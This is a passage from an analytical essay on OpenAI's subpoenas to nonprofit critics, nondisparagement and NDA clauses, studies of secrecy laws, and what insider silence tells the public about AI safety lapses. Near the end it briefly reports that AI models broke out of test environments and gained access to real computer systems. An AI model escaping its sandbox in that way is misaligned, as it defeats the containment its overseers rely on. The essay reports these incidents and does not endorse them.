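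The same litigation provides some support for Kwon's view that lawyers and judges narrow broad requests. Supporters of Proposition 8 demanded documents from groups that had campaigned against it and were not parties to the lawsuit. A court upheld an order to produce the documents even though it considered their relevance "minimal", according to eDiscovery Law's *Perry v. Schwarzenegger, 2010 WL 1135781* (2010). But the court let the groups review only documents that matched a few search terms, and let one group search its central server instead of 75 hard drives. A judge might likewise have told Calvin to search his messages about SB 53 for Musk's name and ignore the rest.

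The table applies both tests to what OpenAI asked of Encode. These are estimates of how a judge would probably have seen each request.

| What OpenAI asked for | Relevance and burden | Associational privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Money from Musk, and his part in founding Encode or in an open letter to OpenAI | Relevant to the counterclaims and easy to answer | Weak objection, because the questions were narrow |
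| Coordination or communication with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute | Relevant as to Musk; doubtful as to Meta after August; weak as to the institute unless Musk was involved | Strong for private planning with the institute |
| All of Encode's funders | Relevant only if one of them was passing on a rival's money | Strong |
| Everything about OpenAI's governance or structure | Related to the lawsuit, but a large search for little useful evidence | Strong for Encode's internal plans, weaker for messages to outsiders |
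| Everything about SB 53 | Irrelevant apart from any involvement by Musk | Strong for Encode's internal plans, weaker for messages to outsiders |
| Any bid for OpenAI | Treated as relevant in July, then postponed in August | Little to protect, since Encode had no known part in a bid |

A court would probably have made Encode answer OpenAI's questions about Musk's money and his role in the group. It would probably have rejected OpenAI's demands for the full donor list and for most of the material the company sought about SB 53 and its own governance.

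### Why Encode could not use a law against silencing critics

California has a law against "strategic lawsuits against public participation" (SLAPPs), which are lawsuits meant to silence critics. Someone sued over their speech on a public issue can ask a judge to throw out the claim early, and the plaintiff must then show that it has a reasonable chance of success. If the plaintiff cannot, the defendant normally recovers their legal fees.

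This law rarely helps people who receive a subpoena, because nobody has made a claim against them that a judge could throw out. OpenAI, for example, was not suing Encode. Federal courts also follow their own rules on discovery.

Suing OpenAI afterwards would not have been much easier. California law protects most statements and demands that people make in a lawsuit, even from bad motives. OpenAI could also have used the anti-SLAPP law in its own defense, since California courts treat taking part in litigation as protected speech.

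Rule 45, which governs subpoenas, offers the more realistic remedy. If a party or lawyer fails to take reasonable steps to avoid an undue burden on the recipient, the court must impose an appropriate sanction. The sanction may include the recipient's lost earnings and reasonable legal fees, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rule. The recipient does not have to prove that the sender wanted to frighten anyone. Another rule lets judges punish lawyers who sign discovery requests for an improper purpose, such as harassment.

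Sanctions are still far from automatic. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Legal Voice, a women's rights group subpoenaed in someone else's lawsuit, was entitled to some protection from the cost of complying, because $20,000 was a significant expense. But the court upheld the trial judge's refusal to impose sanctions, explaining that judges need not punish every subpoena that asks for too much.

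Encode would have had to go to court to seek a sanction. Its written objection had already stopped OpenAI, so a motion would have meant more work and a risk of losing. A large company can therefore start with an excessive demand fairly safely. If the recipient objects, the company can drop the demand, and a judge may never see it.

### What the trial showed about Musk's money

During Musk's cross-examination at the trial on 30 April 2026, his lawyers failed to object to a document and inadvertently opened the door to potentially damaging evidence about his bid for OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026). OpenAI was therefore right to think that the bid could matter to its case, but that does not mean the nonprofits knew anything about it.

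The verdict against Musk did not settle OpenAI's suspicions about whether he had funded any of the seven groups. The jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, according to KTVU, and that decision did not depend on who was paying OpenAI's critics.

Kwon did not claim in his October posts that OpenAI had found a payment. The denials by Encode, the San Francisco Foundation and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity are credible but not sworn evidence.

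The Future of Life Institute is different because Musk is known to have given it money. But he did so in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, and later gave OpenAI nearly four times as much. That donation was not evidence that he directed the institute's work ten years later.

### Effect and motive

There is much better evidence of the subpoenas' effects than of OpenAI's motives. The requests OpenAI published show that it asked for far more than information about Musk. The small groups it subpoenaed had to find lawyers, and complying fully would have risked exposing confidential conversations. All of this would be true even if everyone at OpenAI had acted in good faith.

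Any conclusion about motive has to explain why OpenAI asked for so much. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered similar cases for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving like this. He described the subpoenas as "scorched-earth legal tactics", a phrase the AI researcher Richard Ngo called "extremely hyperbolic". But Lee also offered a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired lawyers who always work this way and had not supervised them closely.

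The demands for "all" documents and for every funder look like standard wording, so careless drafting by the lawyers could explain them. Carelessness is a poor explanation for the requests about legislation, because somebody had to choose which bills to ask each group about.

Kwon's first post also makes it unlikely that the SB 53 request was a mistake. He wrote that OpenAI had been asking for some time who was funding Encode's work on "both this lawsuit and SB53".

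That interest could still have been sincere. Musk had publicly supported SB 1047 in 2024, so OpenAI may have believed he was helping to finance a wider campaign for AI regulation. That belief would justify asking about Musk's involvement in a bill, but not demanding everything a group had written about it.

Some critics blame Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, because of his reputation for aggressive political tactics. Calvin quotes a former campaign colleague of Lehane's who told the New Yorker that the goal of the campaign work had been "intimidation". But a reputation from earlier jobs is weak evidence, and none of these critics has shown that Lehane had any part in the subpoenas.

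OpenAI did not pursue Encode after Encode objected to the subpoena, which is consistent with both fact-finding and intimidation. OpenAI may have wanted the information but expected to lose if it tried to enforce the subpoena. It may also have wanted only to frighten its critics, in which case it had no need to go further once they had received the subpoenas.

OpenAI most likely had mixed motives. It seems to have genuinely suspected Musk, and to have used that suspicion to try to learn about its critics' donors, contacts and plans, with little concern for the burden on the critics. Deliberate intimidation is possible but unproven. The best evidence would be OpenAI's instructions to its outside lawyers, which attorney-client privilege normally keeps secret.

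## What these measures do to the flow of information

OpenAI's subpoenas made its critics spend time and money, whatever the company's motive. It is harder to show that the subpoenas, or the earlier contracts, kept the public from hearing about a safety failure, because people who decide to stay silent rarely disclose that decision. Still, a few insiders have described the pressure, and economists have measured what happened in other industries when the law loosened secrecy clauses.

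### What insiders and nonprofits say it cost them

Beth Barnes signed OpenAI's exit agreement and later led research at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post about former OpenAI staff, she wrote that she and many other researchers had "felt restricted from honestly sharing their criticisms of labs" beyond a few people they trusted.

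But she put little of the blame on the nondisparagement clause. She had assumed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She thought signing probably had some effect, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who keeps agreements. In her experience, NDAs and the companies' informal power were bigger obstacles. A company can lose interest in working with a critic, for example, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Many researchers also want to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners.

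If Barnes is typical, deleting nondisparagement clauses removes only a small part of the pressure. But she may not be, since she had sold her OpenAI equity the year before and her job gave her a separate reason to look neutral.

Another former employee, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, described a secrecy clause that did keep them silent for a time. OpenAI's release email freed them to criticise the company but did not mention their promise to keep the agreement secret. They wanted to acknowledge the release publicly but thought this might break the promise, so they asked OpenAI and said nothing until it gave permission. The fact was harmless, and someone this careful about it would probably be more careful about a damaging one.

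Some staff also show their fear by withholding their names. Wilkins notes that the DeepMind staff who said even an unenforceable clause intimidates people spoke anonymously, as had all four current OpenAI employees who signed *A Right to Warn*. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), a law review note, similarly argues that confidentiality agreements can harm outsiders even when nobody enforces them.

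After OpenAI subpoenaed Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, he tried to buy legal insurance, and every insurer he approached turned him down, Field reports. At least one told him it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," Johnston said, "and that's another way of constraining speech." The other insurers may have had different reasons, such as the risk of covering a one-person group that investigates wealthy companies. Without insurance, Johnston would have to pay for his next legal dispute himself or find a lawyer willing to work for free.

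Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Nathan Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A $20,000 bill would have been more than a quarter of The Midas Project's income for the previous year.

The subpoenas may also have made people less willing to talk to these groups. A former OpenAI employee who is thinking of calling Johnston now knows that the company has demanded Johnston's records and could do so again. James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor, expected the requests to be "chilling" for a similar reason. No source has said publicly that they backed out, but a source who did would be unlikely to say so.

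Johnston and Calvin both kept criticising OpenAI and gave interviews about the subpoenas. Their experience is good evidence that the subpoenas burdened them, but not that the subpoenas silenced critics. If the subpoenas silenced anyone, it was probably another small group that read about them and quietly dropped a plan to campaign against an AI company.

### The list of former OpenAI staff who say they are free to speak

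OpenAI's 2024 memo left outsiders unsure which former staff could now criticise the company. On 30 May, a week after the memo, the LessWrong user aysja published *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* to help them find out. The post gave an incomplete list of former staff and invited anyone free of the nondisparagement clause to say so in a comment or email, with a promise to update that person's entry.

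The idea for the OpenAI list came from "warrant canaries". A US internet company that receives a secret government demand for customer data is often forbidden to reveal it. Some companies therefore publish a statement that they have never received such a demand, and remove it if they receive one. The OpenAI list is a little different because nobody made a statement in advance. It relies on the people who can speak to make the others' silence more noticeable.

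The compilers estimated that over 500 people might have signed the exit agreement, but only five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them from it. In a footnote, they counted seven people who had said the terms did not apply to them, some of whom, like Daniel Kokotajlo, had never signed.

Five out of 500 is only 1 percent, and the compilers suspected that OpenAI had not sent its release to everyone. Kelsey Piper, who had broken the story, disagreed in the comments. About half a dozen former employees who had talked to her before the memo later told her that OpenAI had released them, and she saw no sign that the company had singled them out. She said people who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get the email but could get a release by asking. The only people she knew to be still bound had mutual clauses. She named Ilya Sutskever and thought the former OpenAI staff who now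 lead Anthropic were probably in the same position.

Piper's sample was small, and a person who was still bound might have been afraid to contact her. But by her account, most people who got the email made no immediate public comment. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who had been under the agreement, suggested that some stayed silent because they were still deciding what to say, or did not want to be linked to a controversy or criticise their old employer. Others worried that OpenAI had further ways to retaliate.

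A missing name is therefore very weak evidence that the person is still bound. Suppose that 10 percent of the people on the list were still bound, and that only one in fifty of the rest announced that they were free. Learning that someone had made no announcement would raise the chance that they were bound from 10 percent to 10.2 percent. If everyone who was free had announced it, the same silence would have proved that the person was bound.

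The list also included people who had never been bound. The compilers were especially worried about former staff who had moved into AI policy or safety testing, and at various times singled out at least nine of them. Three had never signed, and a fourth, Barnes, had been released. Hilton added that people in such jobs usually avoid attacking individual companies anyway. The compilers' concern was still reasonable, because a government adviser who has secretly promised not to criticise OpenAI has a conflict of interest that the public ought to know about, even if the promise never affects the advice.

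### What happened when three states narrowed secrecy clauses

Better measurements come from outside AI. In 2019 and 2020, new laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using contracts to hide certain unlawful conduct at work. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, used these laws to study how contracts affect what workers say about their employers. They looked at reviews on Glassdoor, a website where current and former staff anonymously rate a company from one to five stars and describe its pros and cons.

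The three economists use "broad NDA" for any contract that stops workers from sharing information about a company, including a nondisparagement clause, because employers often combine nondisparagement with nondisclosure. Their results therefore cannot show which of the two does more to keep people quiet.

The states passed other laws against harassment at about the same time, so simply comparing reviews before and after each law would have been misleading. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr addressed this in an earlier version of the study, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022). They expected a law about NDAs to matter most in industries where NDAs are common. The share of workers with an NDA ranged from 41 percent in construction to 70 percent in professional, scientific and technical services.

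An invented example shows how the method works. After California's law takes effect, average ratings fall by 0.3 stars in an industry with many NDAs and by 0.1 in an industry with few, a difference of 0.2. Over the same period in Texas, which has not changed its law, ratings fall by 0.05 stars more in the high-NDA industry than in the other. Subtracting the Texas difference from the California difference leaves 0.15 stars as the estimated effect of the law. The subtractions remove anything that affected all Californian industries equally or affected one industry equally in both states.

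The 2022 version covers reviews from January 2015 to June 2021, with more than 3.6 million in the main analysis. The laws lowered the average rating by about 5 percent, or 0.16 stars, in an industry with typical NDA use. The published version's estimate is about 6 percent, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Workers wrote roughly 8 percent more about the cons of their jobs but no more about the pros, and mentions of harassment rose by 24 percent.

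The pattern fits people reporting more of what they already knew better than it fits workplaces suddenly getting worse. Sockin and colleagues found that reviewers became about 20 percent less likely to hide identifying details such as their job title, which suggests that they were less afraid of retaliation. Worse workplaces would have given them little reason to be more open about themselves. Sockin and colleagues also found signs of more complaints to two federal agencies that deal with discrimination and workplace safety.

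The effects are modest. In the 2022 version, about 19 reviews in 1,000 mentioned harassment, and the laws increased that by an estimated four or so. News coverage of NDAs peaked around the time the laws passed, and the economists attribute 20 to 30 percent of the effect on ratings and openness to that publicity. The laws may have worked partly because workers heard in the news that they could speak. That benefit could fade as coverage declined, and the study measures only short-run effects.

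Other studies have found similar changes in the information reaching reporters and regulators, channels that matter more for AI safety. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that companies affected by such laws received more news coverage, particularly about legal issues and social responsibility, and that the articles became more negative. The increase was concentrated among companies with large workforces that were already prominent in the media. *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* (Cheng, Li and Yang) found a significant rise in workplace safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers.

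The effect may be larger at an AI company. A Glassdoor reviewer at a supermarket chain is hidden among thousands of colleagues, while a complaint about one model's biological weapons tests might point to three or four people. AI staff can also have millions of dollars in equity to lose. On the other hand, good AI researchers can easily find another job, which may make them braver than most workers.

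The state laws also freed people to talk only about unlawful conduct, so these studies cannot show how much more people would say if the law protected warnings about legal but dangerous decisions. *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, another study of these laws, points out that employees bound by secrecy clauses probably still pass on information by word of mouth. Researchers at rival AI companies may hear in this way about a rushed test that no regulator learns of.

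### Lawsuits to unmask critics

Much less research measures how lawsuits affect critics. As some indication of how often companies sue, Sockin and colleagues report that more than 100 employers have taken Glassdoor to court to find out who wrote particular reviews, and that most of the suits failed. Reviewers still do not know in advance whether their employer will sue, and they have to consider the chance that a suit will identify them.

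The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken sued at least ten former employees over reviews. Ask The Headhunter's *Every employee’s worst nightmare, getting outed on Glassdoor, could become a reality* quotes Aaron Mackey, a lawyer at the digital rights group EFF, as saying the suit was "designed to harass and silence" current and former staff. That is a critic's opinion of Kraken's motive and does not show how many people the suit silenced.

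A company can often suppress criticism without suing. Sockin and colleagues cite an adviser to personnel managers who recommended sending reviewers a strong letter and a copy of their signed agreement, which may persuade them to delete the review. They also describe Pariss Athena, who talked on a podcast about racism at a large technology company where she had interned. She then remembered that she had signed an NDA and asked the host to take the episode down, although nobody had sued her. A count of lawsuits would miss both kinds of case.

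### An invented example of what silence tells the public

Suppose an AI company has promised to run a safety test, and the public thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it secretly skipped the test. If it did, ten employees know. Each decides independently whether to speak out, and nobody raises a false alarm. The numbers in this example are invented.

First suppose that each of the ten would speak out with a probability of 20 percent. If the company skipped the test, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11 percent. If it ran the test, silence is certain. The public hears nothing and updates its estimate:

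(0.5 × 0.107) ÷ (0.5 × 0.107 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.10

Given the silence, the estimated chance of a lapse falls from 50 percent to about 10 percent. The public can be fairly confident in the company, even though any one employee would probably have kept quiet about a lapse.

If a clause cuts each person's probability of speaking from 20 percent to 2 percent, the chance that all ten stay silent about a skipped test rises to 0.98^10, or about 82 percent. Hearing nothing should then lower the public's estimate of the chance of a lapse only slightly, from 50 percent to about 45 percent.

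The clause also hurts a company that kept its promise. Its employees' silence is no longer good evidence in its favour, so the public has little more reason to trust it than to trust a company that cheated.

A secret clause is worse than a public one, because the public does not know to discount insiders' silence. People who assume that insiders are free to talk will estimate 10 percent when the correct figure is 45 percent. OpenAI's secret exit agreement created this risk.

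The example depends heavily on how much a clause deters people, and its drop from 20 percent to 2 percent is far larger than any effect in the Glassdoor study, where mentions of harassment rose by 24 percent after the laws changed. If a clause reduced speech by a matching amount, each employee's chance of speaking would fall only from 20 percent to about 16 percent, and silence from all ten would still lower the chance that a lapse had occurred to about 15 percent. The study probably understates how much a clause deters someone who has signed one, since many of the workers had no NDA and all of them could post anonymously. But the calculation shows that a modest deterrent may do little damage when ten people know.

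The clause does more damage when fewer people know about the lapse. If only three employees would have noticed it, and each has a 20 percent chance of speaking, their silence lowers the estimated probability of a lapse only to about 34 percent. If the clause reduces each employee's chance of speaking to 2 percent, the estimate stays at about 48 percent.

Real employees also do not decide independently, because they fear the same lawyers and often have the same equity at stake. Suppose that half the time something frightens all ten into silence, such as the dismissal of a colleague, and that otherwise each has a 20 percent chance of speaking. Silence from all ten then lowers the chance of a lapse only to about 36 percent, because when they share one fear, their silence is not much stronger evidence than the silence of a single witness.

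### The warnings that came out anyway

Plenty of criticism has become public despite these measures, and the measures have sometimes prompted more of it. Calvin's post about his subpoena went viral, and current and former OpenAI staff joined in the criticism. The subpoenas probably made far more people aware of Encode and The Midas Project.

The attention did not entirely help the critics. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained to Field that coverage of the subpoenas was crowding out what she considered the bigger issue, OpenAI's restructuring. There is no evidence that OpenAI planned this, though a company might accept a week of bad publicity about its lawyers if it meant less discussion of who would control its charitable assets.

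Confidential information also kept leaving OpenAI. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that on 1 October 2026 the company said it had parted with three researchers who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety group, according to *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info* (Washenko, 2026). Confidentiality rules therefore do not stop everyone, but the three lost their jobs, and their colleagues will have noticed. The allegation that a safety group received the information does not establish that it concerned a safety failure.

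A series of public warnings that began in the summer of 2026 is the best evidence against a general silence among AI company staff. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI development. In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

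Two Anthropic employees then backed him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. This was a considerable change, at least at Anthropic, from 2024, when no current OpenAI employee signed *A Right to Warn* by name.

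A month later David Robinson left OpenAI, where he had written the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in the Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that the rush from one launch to the next kept OpenAI from taking enough care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his remark that the company "has thrived by trial and error". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

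These people clearly felt able to criticise their employers, but they spoke more than two years after OpenAI released most former staff from its nondisparagement clause and Anthropic promised not to enforce its own against safety concerns. Their warnings therefore cannot show that the old clauses were harmless, and are at least as consistent with the idea that removing the clauses helped.

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Staff may have spoken up because they were more alarmed rather than because they were freer to speak.

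The warnings that made the news were also mostly ones that an NDA permits. Coxon and Robinson criticised their companies' priorities and culture, and Hubinger gave his own estimate of the danger. Marks mentioned models hacking their way out of tests, but the companies had already disclosed those incidents. An employee who wanted to reveal that a particular test had never taken place would still have had to break a confidentiality promise. The resignations are strong evidence that insiders can now voice general alarm, but much weaker evidence that they can report a specific broken commitment.

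### How to measure what people held back

Counting insiders' warnings cannot show whether these measures suppress information, because nobody knows how many warnings there would have been without them. If five insiders speak out in a year, the number who had something to say may have been five or fifty. Those who speak are also unlikely to be typical. Senior researchers can expect other job offers, so their speaking out is weak evidence that a junior tester on a work visa would do the same.

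Hilton made much the same point about OpenAI's exit agreements. He thought enforcing one would have made the company look terrible, so what mattered was how constrained individuals felt, which outsiders had little insight into. Some may have felt very constrained, and others may never have noticed the clause.

Companies could publish some of the missing information. OpenAI, for example, knows how many departing employees received its old exit agreement, how many refused to sign it, how many still have mutual non-disparagement clauses, and whether it has ever excluded a critic from a tender offer. Publishing this would not reveal trade secrets. It would show how widely the pressure applied, though not what people would have said without it.

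Researchers could look for that by copying the Glassdoor study and comparing how often former OpenAI staff criticised the company before and after May 2024. Former Google DeepMind staff in Britain, whose contracts did not change until later, could serve as the comparison group. The small numbers would be a problem. A rise in public criticism from 4 to 6 percent of 500 former employees would mean only ten more people, and one alarming incident could explain all of them.

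An experiment would give clearer evidence. Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026), in *Clause and Effect*, worked with two finance firms to randomly include or omit a noncompete clause, a promise not to work for a rival, in about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. Removing the clause increased movement between the two firms by 36 to 52 percent. An AI company is unlikely to let economists do this with its nondisparagement clauses, but researchers could randomly assign engineers different hypothetical contracts and ask what they would do if they discovered that a test had been skipped. People may overstate their willingness to speak up in a survey, but this would matter less when comparing responses to different contracts.

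Counts of complaints to regulators would also help. A US Government Accountability Office report on NDAs and whistleblowing includes federal figures on fraud reports by category. California's summaries of SB 53 reports will add to these from 2027. A rise in reports could mean that companies had become more careless or that employees had become more willing to talk, so the figures would need something to compare them with.

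Independent audits could help estimate what share of safety lapses insiders report. Suppose auditors examine several AI companies and find 20 broken safety commitments, three of which insiders had already reported to the public or a regulator. This would suggest that insiders report about 15 percent of such lapses. The estimate would be reliable only if the auditors found the lapses without tips from the same insiders, and if the lapses they found were no easier to spot than those they missed. Researchers could then ask the people who had known about the other 17 why they had not reported them.

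In her comment, Barnes supported a simpler idea that she credited to another researcher. A company would mark certain public statements as especially important, such as a promise to stop development if a model became dangerously capable. Employees could anonymously add corrections, which the company would have to display beside the statement. If staff trusted the anonymity, an uncorrected promise would be evidence that the company was keeping it.
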